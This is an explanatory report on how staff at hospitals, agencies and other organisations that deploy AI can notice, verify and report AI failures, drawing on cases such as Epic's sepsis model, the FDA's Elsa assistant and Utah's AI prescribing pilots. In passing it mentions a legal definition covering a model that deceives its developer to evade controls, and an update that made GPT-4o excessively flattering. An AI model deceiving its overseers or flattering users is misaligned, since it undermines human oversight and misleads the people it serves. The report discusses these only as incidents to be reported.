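# How staff at organisations that deploy AI can report its failures

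## Who deploys AI and who can report on it

Hospitals, banks, employers and public agencies often use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that another company built. For example, a hospital may buy software that drafts clinical notes, or a recruiter may license a tool that sorts CVs. When such a system fails, the staff who use it or handle complaints about it are often the first to notice. The company that built it may never learn of the failure unless one of them reports it.

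Other industries have long relied on such reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, credit systematic incident monitoring with safety gains in aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws requiring reports of AI incidents, and that these laws did not cover most AI systems in use worldwide.

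### Developers and deployers

A developer is an organisation that builds an AI model or system. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, whether or not it built the system. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses the term "provider" for the developer. The term also covers any body that has a system built for it and puts that system into service under its own name. The article defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. This definition covers a hospital that uses AI but not a patient who asks a chatbot about a rash at home.

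Several organisations may be involved when an AI model causes harm. For example, one company trains a large language model, a general-purpose model that other firms can build into many products. A software vendor builds it into a tool that turns spoken consultations into draft clinical notes. A hospital buys the tool and connects it to its patient records. A nurse then reads a draft and treats a patient based on it. In EU terms, the model company and the vendor are both providers, the hospital is the deployer, and a reseller between the vendor and the hospital would be a distributor.

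An error that starts in the model passes through two companies and a hospital before it reaches anyone who knows the patient and can recognise it. A report has to go back through the same organisations, but the nurse may know only the name on the vendor's login screen. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty from the companies' side: the warning signs of an incident may be scattered among cloud companies, partner firms and the makers of downstream applications, none of which can see them all.

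One organisation can also be both developer and deployer. The EU AI Act allows for this in its reference to supplying a system "for own use". If a hospital's data team builds a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate, and the hospital runs it on its own wards, the nurse and the engineer share an employer. The nurse's report can then reach the engineer without leaving the hospital, but a complaint about the tool is also a complaint about colleagues.

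The meaning of "deploy" varies between sources. *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), a law on the largest AI models that also protects some whistleblowers at the companies that build them, defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties. Under that definition, the deployer is the model company, not the hospital that uses the model. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which governs a public collection of cases in which AI did harm or nearly did, uses "deployers" more broadly, to include private users and even attackers. Anyone filling in a form that asks for "the deployer" should check which meaning the form uses.

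### Who counts as an insider

A deployer insider is an employee, contractor or other worker at a deployer who sees the AI system in use or its effects. The most obvious examples are front-line users, such as a nurse who works with AI-drafted notes or a loan officer who works with AI-generated scores. Some deployers also employ people to review AI output before anyone acts on it.

Other staff never use the tool but have part of the evidence. IT staff can see when the vendor installed an update, and data staff may notice that the number of recorded allergies jumped the week after. A complaint handler may have letters from ten patients on ten wards, each of whom thinks the mistake happened only to them. A compliance officer has the contract and knows what performance the vendor promised.

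Contractors also belong on the list, because agency nurses and outsourced IT teams do much of this work. Their legal position is weaker, or at least less clear. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a state working group for the governor, notes that most existing whistleblower protections apply to all of an organisation's employees, and treats whether they extend to contractors as a central question for AI.

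Patients, job applicants and borrowers can also report failures, but they are not insiders. Each usually knows only their own case, and many will not know that an AI system was involved.

### Incident reports and whistleblowing

An incident report is a record of a failure, sent through a routine safety or compliance channel. It does not have to accuse anyone. Whistleblowing is a worker's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation.

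Incident reporting and whistleblowing serve different purposes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists what institutions can do with incident information: fix a system so that the same harm does not recur, spot new kinds of risk, check whether a safeguard works, or price insurance. None of these uses depends on finding a culprit. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) treats whistleblower programmes as a way to uncover breaches of AI regulation. Drawing on 30 cases in 15 industries, it concludes that such programmes work better when they pay whistleblowers, protect them, let them stay anonymous and advise them beforehand, and when the programme itself has enough staff and money. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, before hospital chatbots, so they are evidence about whistleblowing in general. The recommendations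 still suit someone taking a serious risk, but a nurse who logs a wrong line in a clinical note should not need a reward or a lawyer. If she feels that she does, the reporting system has a problem.

An incident report can lead to whistleblowing. Suppose the nurse reports a draft note with a false allergy in it, without blaming anyone. Nobody replies, and over the next six weeks she finds three more such notes. When she asks, a manager tells her to correct them by hand and take the matter no further, because the hospital has just renewed the contract. She now knows that people with the power to deal with a danger to patients are aware of it and have chosen not to act. If she reports that to the hospital's board or a regulator, she is blowing the whistle, even though the software fault is the same one she reported in the first week.

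She may not notice when this happens. A protected disclosure is a report that an employer may not legally punish a worker for making. Whether her first, routine report already qualifies depends on the country and on what she wrote. A dated copy of that report may be her best evidence that the hospital knew.

Public discussion of AI whistleblowing has mostly focused on people who develop AI, rather than staff who use it at work, such as nurses. The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites, came from AI researchers and from current and former employees of the companies that build the most advanced models. They may know what a model did in testing, whereas a nurse who knows what a model did to a patient's record probably could not say which model it was.

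### What counts as an AI incident

In ordinary use, an AI incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not, because someone caught it or because of luck. Official and semi-official definitions vary a good deal, most of all on near misses.

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote the definition of an AI incident that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses. It covers physical and psychological injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment, whether from misuse or malfunction. An event is an incident only if the harm has happened. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is an "AI hazard", a category that explicitly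 includes near misses.

The AI Incident Database includes some near misses. Atherton and McGregor define an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part, and a near harm counts only if something independent of the system prevented the damage. A robot's dangerous movement is a near harm if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. Atherton and McGregor also presume that errors that never leave testing or private drafting do not count. The database works from public sources, so it can include a near miss only once it becomes public, and probably most never do. An older coding of 100 incidents on the database's website has 15 near misses, 41 cases of actual harm and 44 that the coders could not classify. These figures do not show how common near misses are in a workplace.

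Legal definitions are narrower, because they trigger duties. A "serious incident" under the EU AI Act is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

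The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) confirms that the Act neither defines a plain "incident" nor requires anyone to report one. The Commission argues that without a high bar, authorities would receive a stream of reports that call for no action. Mengesha and colleagues object that the definition of a "serious incident" excludes many harms that are serious by common-sense standards.

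When the developer of one of the most powerful general-purpose models reports a serious incident, the report should include patterns from its monitoring that may be connected with the event, such as data on near misses, according to the law firm act legal's summary *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. By then, the harm has already occurred.

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrower again. It covers four kinds of event involving frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The first two are theft of or tampering with the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and loss of control of the model, if either results in death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.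 The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. As Sidhu and colleagues observe, this deception counts even if no harm follows. It is the closest the statute comes to covering near misses, but hospital staff would rarely be able to observe it because it concerns the developer's own controls. New York has since adopted the same definition.

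### One false allergy under four definitions

The nurse's first report is about a draft note in which the tool wrote "allergic to penicillin" for a patient who has no such allergy. She remembered giving him penicillin the month before and deleted the line before a doctor prescribed anything. If she had missed it, the doctor might have chosen a less suitable antibiotic and the patient might have stayed in hospital longer.

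| Definition | The nurse catches the error | Nobody catches it and the patient's stay is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Perset and Aranda for the OECD: AI incident | No; it is an AI hazard | Yes |
| Atherton and McGregor for the AI Incident Database: AI incident | Doubtful | Yes, if a public source documents it |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | No | Probably, though the duty to report it depends on the type of system |
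| State of California: critical safety incident | No | No |

How to classify the doubtful entry depends on why she was reading the note, so the hospital's rota could lead to different answers for two identical errors. Atherton and McGregor count human operators and workflows as possible parts of an AI system. If the hospital required her to check the note, her correction looks like a built-in safeguard working as intended, and the event is excluded. If she opened the record by chance and happened to remember the patient, her correction looks more like the action of the worker who cuts the robot's power. Even then, the exclusion for private drafting might apply, since the draft never became the final note.

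The European Commission counts a longer hospital stay as serious harm to health, and it accepts indirect causes, such as a doctor relying on a wrong analysis. But the EU AI Act's reporting duty would cover the uncaught error only if the system is high-risk, a category of closely regulated uses that includes hiring, credit and medical devices. If the tool is itself a medical device, the Act's *Article 73* limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights and leaves injuries to the law on devices. That law defines incidents more broadly. Its definition, quoted in the Commission's draft, includes any malfunction of a device on the market, so even the error that the nurse caught could qualify, although meeting the definition does not by itself create a duty to report.

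In California the answer would be no even if the patient had died, because one death from a wrong note involves no stolen model weights or loss of control and is far below the threshold of 50 people.

So three of the four definitions exclude the caught error, and the fourth may well exclude it too. The vendor would still benefit from knowing about it, because the next false allergy may reach a nurse who has never met the patient. The legal definitions settle what an organisation must send to an authority, but they are a poor guide to what its staff should write down, because a hospital that copies one onto its internal form will lose reports like this one. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses as a formal part of detecting problems, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They also leave open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many,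 so the hospital would have to decide for itself if the same false allergy turned up on ten wards.

### From noticing to a change in the system

Sidhu and colleagues treat monitoring, reporting and analysis as the main stages in handling incidents. A report from someone who works at a deployer goes through more steps, and it can stop at any of them.

1. Someone notices that an output is wrong, or that its effects are.
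2. That person checks whether the AI system was involved and records what happened while the evidence still exists.
3. They decide whether to speak, with whatever they fear or expect from their employer in mind.
4. Someone inside the deployer receives the report, judges how urgent it is and replies.
5. If the employer ignores the report or punishes the person who made it, the law of the country determines what protection that person has.
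6. The deployer or the worker takes the report outside, to the vendor, the model's developer, a regulator or the public. The EU AI Act's *Article 26* will oblige deployers of high-risk systems to pass on serious incidents, from December 2027 at the earliest.
7. The developer or regulator works out the cause, and someone changes the model, the product built on it or the way people supervise it.

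## What staff at deployers see that developers do not

The nurse recognised that the allergy was false because she remembered giving the patient penicillin a month earlier. The same event would look like a success on the vendor's computers, because the software received a recording, returned a note in the right format within seconds and logged no fault.

Developers search for failures after release. Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs as it runs, slower programs that re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic checks of stored logs. But the filters look for content that is harmful in itself or breaks the developer's rules, such as instructions for making a weapon. A false entry of "allergic to penicillin" uses ordinary clinical language, and only someone who knows the patient or reads the rest of the record can spot the error.

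### What automatic monitoring misses

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed Microsoft's internal log of incidents in the cloud services through which customers use models such as GPT-4. The log covers June 2020 to February 2024 and holds hundreds of thousands of incidents. People reported 38.3% of them, and automatic monitors caught the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%.

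The figure counts Microsoft's own engineers together with its customers, so it is not the share of failures that staff at deployers found. "Incident" also has a broader meaning here than in the definitions of an AI incident, since most of the entries concern slow or broken services and many will have harmed nobody.

The study is more useful for explaining why the monitors missed so much. One monitor it describes raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. It would not detect a tool that answers every call with a plausible falsehood, because none of those calls would count as failures. Chen and colleagues classed 14.5% of the most severe incidents as "invalid inference", in which the model runs normally but its output is poor, or a content filter lets through or blocks the wrong thing. Users often found and reported these incidents.

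That 14.5% is a poor measure of how common wrong outputs are. An error entered the log only if a monitor or a person raised it. The severe incidents were mostly ones that disrupted many customers at once, so they would not have included a false allergy at one hospital.

The gap may also have narrowed since early 2024. Nearly half of the generative AI services in the study were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from ones designed for other kinds of software. Better monitors should catch more outages and slow responses. They seem less likely to catch a fluent but false statement about a particular patient, because the data they receive may not include the fact that contradicts it.

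At Microsoft, 6.6% of the reports from people were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those from monitors. But reports from people took longer to resolve, and Microsoft had to pass 14.3% of them from one team to another, compared with about 9% of the monitors' reports. A monitor's alert usually identifies the service at fault and includes diagnostic data, while a customer may know only that the answer was wrong.

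### Outcomes appear in the deployer's records

The effects of an AI output often appear later, where the developer does not see them. A bank that uses a model to score borrowers learns whether they repaid, and a hospital that uses one to score patients' risk learns whether they fell ill. The developer has its model's scores but may never receive the outcomes, and without them it cannot tell whether the scores were accurate.

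A study of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how much a deployer can learn by comparing a model's predictions with what happened to patients. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, built the model and sold it to hospitals across the United States. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, by comparing its scores with which patients developed sepsis. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of the stays.

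Wong and colleagues' main measure was the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random stay with sepsis than to a random stay without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts on 18% of all stays.

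A nurse could not have worked this out alone on a shift. She would notice false alerts because each one interrupted her, but she would not recognise missed cases as failures of the model, since they produce no alert and look like any other patient getting worse. The people who identified both problems worked for the deployer and needed access to a year of scores and diagnoses to do it. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, the health news site STAT reported in 2022.

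### Local data and settings change what a model does

Epic's advice reflects a general difficulty. A developer tests a model on the data it has, with the settings it expects. A deployer connects the model to its own records, writes its own instructions and gives it to staff who use it in ways nobody planned. If a hospital stores old and current allergies in the same field, a note-drafting tool may repeat an allergy that a doctor ruled out years ago. The developer doesn't have the hospital's records, so it could test the model for months without seeing that error.

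Microsoft's log contains failures of this sort too. Chen and colleagues traced 14.1% of the severe incidents to how customers used the service. In some cases, engineers resolved the problem by advising a customer to rewrite the prompts that had led the model to return unexpected content. Microsoft learned about these cases through support tickets, and a customer who worked around the problem without contacting Microsoft would not have created one.

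The person who notices an error does not have to know whether it comes from the model or from the local set-up, since whoever investigates it is responsible for finding that out.

### Elsa at the FDA

The same tool can also behave differently for two people in the same organisation. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices, gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, which runs on Anthropic's large language model Claude. Al-Faruque (2025) spoke to several officials for *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*. They asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals at work. One reviewer had uploaded test reports, asked Elsa questions about them and checked the answers, and found only two minor mistakes. Two senior officials asked Elsa who led the agency, and it named a commissioner who had already left. According to its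 disclaimer, Elsa's knowledge ended in April 2024.

Later that month the FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate", meaning that it can't invent facts or sources. Regulatory Focus (2025), in *FDA*, reported that he later clarified that he meant only the mode in which Elsa answers from a library of documents and must cite them. Staff who used it without a library could get invented material, as with any other large language model. Even the narrower claim is too strong. Requiring citations makes answers easier to check, but a model can cite a real document and still misstate its contents.

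In July, CNN published the accounts of six current and former FDA employees. Three had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. Three said that it invented studies and misrepresented real ones. One of them said its output was unreliable unless staff had time to check it. Elsa also could not open many of the documents that reviewers need to judge whether a product is safe and effective, according to CNN's story as carried by NBC Palm Springs (2025).

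The agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, told CNN that he had "not heard those specific concerns" and that staff were free not to use the tool. In Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025), a spokesperson for the health department, the FDA's parent body, said that CNN had taken the agency's information out of context and had led its story with disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. Walsh, by contrast, acknowledged the problem and compared Elsa with other large language models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*.

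Six people's accounts are too few to establish how often Elsa was wrong, since by Walsh's count about 6,000 staff were using it each week. People who talk to a journalist are also more likely than their colleagues to have a complaint. But this complaint was easy to verify, because anyone can look up whether a study exists. Walsh had also said in June that Elsa could invent things outside its document libraries. The good and bad accounts can both be true, because the satisfied reviewer had given Elsa the documents it needed, and summarising a meeting is a different task from recalling the scientific literature.

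Commissioner Makary heard about the invented studies from the press. Either staff had not reported them inside the agency, or their reports had not reached him.

### Contracts and hosting can keep logs from the developer

A developer could find some of these errors by reading what people typed and what the model answered, but it does not have that text for many workplaces.

Some developers offer business customers zero data retention, which means the developer keeps neither the prompt nor the answer after returning the answer. There are sometimes exceptions for legal duties or suspected misuse. These exceptions differ between developers and change over time, so a compliance officer should check the current contract before assuming that the vendor can look up last month's output. Checking that contract may not be enough, because the vendor will have separate terms with the company that supplies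 the model.

Private hosting has a similar effect, because the deployer or its cloud company runs the model in a closed environment and the prompts stay there. Medical Economics, for example, describes the FDA's Elsa as Claude running in a secure cloud for government work. Walsh said that the FDA did not expose its models to the internet or train them on its data. If Elsa cited a study that does not exist, Anthropic would probably find out only from the FDA or the news.

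Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to copy. A hospital can download such a model and run it on its own machines, and the developer may not know that the hospital uses it.

Regulators sometimes impose such limits themselves. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments, bars the company from transferring patients' data to third parties, with listed exceptions. A technical supplier may receive the data only to provide services that Nolla needs for the project. Before giving individual cases to the state or an approved auditor for external validation of the system, Nolla must remove the details that identify the patient.

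These rules exist for good reasons, and few patients would want a model company to keep recordings of their appointments. But the rules also mean that if the deployer does not keep its own copy of a wrong output, there may be no copy anywhere.

### Staff correct errors without reporting them

Even a developer with full logs would miss errors that users fix themselves. A nurse who deletes a false line from a draft note and signs it has done her job, so she may not report the error. If the vendor receives the final version, it can see that she changed the draft but not why, and most edits will be matters of style.

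This also happens on a larger scale in social work in the United Kingdom. Many councils now use AI tools that record a conversation between a social worker and a client, transcribe it and draft the official notes. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, presents a study of these tools by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body where she works. From spring to autumn 2025, the institute interviewed social workers who had used the tools in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* gives the number as 39 social workers, plus senior staff who bought or evaluated the tools, but CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for social care, includes managers in the 39.

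Almost all the social workers said the tools brought real benefits, and Parker argues that they could give staff much more time with the people in their care. The study also found errors that could do serious damage. The charity CARE (2026) reports that 85 local authorities use such tools and that some official records contained false warnings that a person had thought about suicide. Such a warning can change how every later professional treats the person, who may never read the file.

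Interviews with 39 people show that some errors got past the social worker who was supposed to check the draft, but they cannot show how often this happens. The errors that social workers caught and deleted are harder to count. Government Technology reports that the councils' own evaluations concentrated on efficiency and not on the effects on people who receive care. An evaluation of that kind would record the minutes that a tool saved but not the false sentences that social workers removed before signing, so the vendor would hear that the pilot had gone well.

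An older American case shows that such corrections can be good yet tell the developer little. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016 a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a glitch fed the tool wrong data, so it showed wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

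They could do this because they had other information, such as the caller's account and the family's history. But an override affects only one case, and the people who maintain the tool do not learn from it that the inputs are broken. The pattern became visible only when researchers compared the wrong scores with the right ones. A later study in the same county, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022), also found value in the screeners' judgement. The gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation was 9% with the screeners' decisions, and would have been 20% if the county had followed the tool alone.

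A deployer can recover some of this information with little effort by having its software ask for and record a reason whenever someone overrides a score or deletes a clinical fact. The question has to be short, or busy staff will choose any answer that lets them continue.

### What insiders cannot see

Staff at a deployer also have blind spots, the most basic being that they see only one site. A loan officer who sees three strange scores in a month cannot tell whether the model has a defect or the month was unusual. A developer that serves 200 banks could compare the banks' reports if it received them.

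Even staff on site cannot see some failures, such as the missed sepsis cases at Michigan. The problem is worse in hiring, where a recruiter whose tool wrongly rejects a good candidate will normally never meet that candidate. Sidhu and colleagues point out that developers and deployers may both miss some incidents, especially those whose effects are spread thinly over many people. In those cases, only the people affected can report the failure.

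Staff may also trust the system too much. The false suicide warnings entered official records even though a professional could have removed them, and the Allegheny screeners still followed some of the wrong scores. Walsh described the FDA's staff as a safeguard, calling them "really brilliant people" who know when something is not right. That is plausible for an expert reading about her own subject with time to spare. It is less convincing for the employee who called every unchecked answer unreliable, because the tool was meant to save time. A reviewer who has seen fifty correct summaries in a row also has good reason to read the next one less carefully, and is then more likely to miss an error.

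Few users know which version of a model they are using, when it last changed or what data the developer trained it on, so they may not be able to say exactly what failed. The health department used this against CNN's sources, who had reported that Elsa invented studies, by saying that some of them had never tried the current version. The reply did not disprove the reports, but it had some force, because nobody can tell whether a fault still exists without knowing when it occurred and in which version.

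Staff can be right about an error and wrong about its cause. The FDA reviewer who found two minor mistakes thought that Elsa's errors came from its April 2024 cut-off date. An old cut-off explains why Elsa named the wrong commissioner, but not why it cited a study that never existed. Engineers have the same difficulty, even with more data. Chen and colleagues found that a single symptom can have many causes, and that a bad output may come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a software bug or misuse. A staff report is most reliable on what the tool produced and how the person knew it was wrong. Someone else needs to check any theory it offers about the cause.

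### Automation removes witnesses

All of this assumes that a staff member is present when the AI system fails, and some deployers are now removing that person. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised it to let an AI system issue initial prescriptions for acne, which the company describes as a first in the United States. An adult in Utah downloads the app, answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. In 10 to 15 minutes the system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

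Physicians check the system's work less and less as the pilot goes on. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the company's plan:

| Stage | What physicians check | When they check it |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription, by two physicians independently | Before it reaches the patient |
| Up to 500 patients | Every case, by one physician | Afterwards, at least weekly |
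| After that | A 10% sample, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation | Monthly, for the sample |

The company needs written approval from the state to move from one stage to the next. It must also meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with the physicians and no serious adverse events.

This design is cautious compared with most AI deployments, and acne is a sensible place to start because its treatments are well understood and the risks are low. But meeting the targets would prove less than it may seem to. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 500 patients, the upper limit is about 0.6%. A 95% agreement rate also means physicians could disagree with one prescription in 20.

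The last stage matters most, because it has no planned end within the pilot and would cover the most patients if the service grows. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and makes the same mistake in five of them. If a physician checks a random 100, the chance of missing all five mistakes is about 59% (0.9⁵). After three such months, the chance that no physician has seen any of the 15 mistakes is still about 21%. In the second stage, a physician would have looked at all of them within about a week.

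A physician must review any case with side effects or an escalation, whether or not it is in the sample, which closes part of this gap. But this rule works when something draws attention to the case. A patient whose rash was never acne may find that the cream does nothing and stop using it. Patients can message a physician through the app at no extra cost, but they would first have to suspect something was wrong.

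Under its agreement with the Utah Department of Commerce, Nolla is fully responsible for monitoring the system, and the state's permission is not an endorsement. Nolla may not use its terms of service to avoid liability for physical harm caused by the system's outputs, so it has a financial reason to look for mistakes. But it has fewer people who could notice them than a clinic where a doctor examines each patient.

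Utah took the same approach in an earlier pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The system sends each prescription straight to a pharmacy, so a pharmacist still handles every case. According to a comparison quoted in Drug Topics (2026), the pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who asks for more lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, but the system cannot. The pharmacist also knows what other medicines the patient is collecting. She works for neither the developer nor the company that runs the system, and if she finds a dangerous renewal, she needs to know where to report it.

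## Checking and recording a suspected AI failure

A nurse who finds a false allergy in a patient's record, or a pharmacist who stops a dangerous prescription renewal, may have only five minutes before the next patient. That is enough time to write down what happened, but rarely enough to work out why. They should first record what the system did, then what it should have done, what harm followed or nearly followed, and whether the same thing has happened before.

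### What to establish

A record of what the system did should include its exact output, the time, the case number and the product name. "The draft said 'allergic to penicillin'" is more useful than "the AI got confused about allergies". The exact words matter because a language model may produce different text the next time, so staff may be unable to recreate the original. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template in which reporters describe observable behaviour first and leave causes for a later field.

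The report needs to cite a source for what the AI should have done. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a draft note at one cardiology clinic that contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about their cancer. Someone who read only the note might see nothing wrong with it, so the report has to add that the cardiologist gave no such advice. For the false allergy, the nurse can cite the medication chart that shows last month's dose of penicillin, which is better evidence than her memory.

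It also helps to say whether the error came from something said in the conversation. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had doctors at the University of California, Davis, sort errors in AI-drafted notes into accidental inclusions, hallucinations, omissions and bias. An accidental inclusion is something a person said but the tool recorded wrongly, such as a spouse's anxiety drug listed as the patient's. A hallucination is something nobody said. If the nurse's patient had mentioned his wife's penicillin allergy, engineers would look at how the tool tells people apart. If nobody had mentioned penicillin, they might look at the old records the tool can read.

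A report of harm should give the order of events and leave open whether one event caused another. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied 943 reports to the FDA about devices that use AI. Two were labelled "death", but neither report's text gave any reason to think the device was involved.

If nobody was harmed, the report should say who caught the error and how. Dixon and Frase (2025) argue in *AI Incidents* that near misses can reveal the conditions that prevented harm. If a clinician writes "I happened to remember this patient", the hospital learns that it was relying on luck. In Taylor and colleagues' study, doctors rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, which works for near misses too. An irrelevant detail about computer use scored 1, and a false statement that the patient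 had diabetes scored 4. Each doctor used their own judgement, so a hospital that copies the scale should first agree on some examples.

A staff member can check whether the error recurs by asking colleagues and looking back at notes she is entitled to read. She can do this after she reports, since one clear case is enough for a first report.

### Separating four causes

The false allergy could come from the model, the vendor's product, the hospital's settings or data, or the person using the tool. The basic test is to repeat the task with only one part changed. If the error disappears, the changed part probably contributed to it. Staff should do this with an invented patient in a test system, because repeated runs on a live record could create more false notes.

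| Suspected cause | Example | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A doctor records under the wrong patient's name | A trained colleague repeats the task by the instructions | The error disappears |
| Deployer's configuration or data | The hospital's records contain an allergy that a doctor ruled out years ago | IT staff run the same recording with a blank patient record, then with the vendor's default settings | The error disappears in either run |
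| Vendor's product | An update changed the instructions that the product sends to the model | The vendor runs the same case on the previous version, with the same model | The error disappears |
| Model | The model adds an allergy to an accurate transcript, despite clear instructions | The vendor substitutes another model and changes nothing else | The error disappears, and returns with the original model |

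A nurse can arrange the first test and the hospital's IT staff the second. The other two usually need the vendor.

Someone should first check what went into the system. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated appointments in which a human interpreter made 20 errors. One AI note-taking product repeated 11 of them in its notes, and another repeated 12. Errors in interpreting the patient's words reached the notes far more often than errors in interpreting the clinician's, probably because the products also had the clinician's original words. Since the errors began with the interpreter, changing the model might not have corrected the notes.

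Changing one part at a time matters because several parts affect the result. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that, in an intensive care unit, different models wrote different notes from the same instructions, and that better instructions also improved the notes. If a vendor changes both the model and the instructions in one update and the false allergies stop, nobody will know which change stopped them.

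One repeat is not enough to rule out a failure, so a vendor that tried once and "could not reproduce the problem" has learned very little. If a tool makes an error in one run out of ten, ten runs will all be free of it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and thirty runs about 4% of the time.

Some evidence supports checking data and settings first. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models and traced the main reliability problems to the environment, configuration and deployment, not to flaws in the models. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* summarises a study of 266 safety events, of which 82% involved problems in getting the AI the data it needed and only 11% involved problems with the device, including its algorithms. Human factors made up a larger share of the events in which patients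 were harmed.

Neither sample matches a hospital that buys a finished language-model product. People who run open-source models set them up themselves, so they will run into more set-up problems. But data and settings are the easiest things for a deployer to check, so it makes sense to check those first.

Several causes can also combine to produce a failure. For example, a patient might get the wrong drug only if the records list an out-of-date allergy, the model doesn't take account of the date beside it, and a doctor signs without reading. The tests show where a change would help, but they don't determine who is to blame.

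### Why a report should not wait for the cause

A nurse who waits to report a fault until she knows its cause may never report it, because she cannot run half of these tests. While she waits, the fault can affect other patients, and the logs that would explain it may expire. Even developers can be unsure of a cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts that the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination.

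A report that describes what was wrong with a result can help engineers even if it does not explain the cause. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRCA*, built a method at Huawei for finding where a long automated task first went wrong. It starts from the user's complaint about the result and traces the error back through the steps. On a set of failures that came with user feedback, it found about a third more of the true causes than the best existing method, though the comparison does not show how much of that gain came from the feedback.

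Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's form for serious incidents also requires only a likely cause at first, and leaves the definite cause to the final report.

Many reports leave out basic facts. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and found that 34.5% had too little information to tell whether AI had contributed. In Babic and colleagues' larger set of 943 reports, 32% had no event date and 30% did not give the reporter's occupation, compared with 21.9% and 12.7% for medical devices in general. In one case, the maker of a blood glucose meter wrote that the user had refused to troubleshoot and that it did not have enough information to investigate. Most of the 943 reports concerned two products, one of them this meter, which the company sells directly to consumers. Hospital staff may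 therefore do better than these figures suggest.

### What a useful record contains

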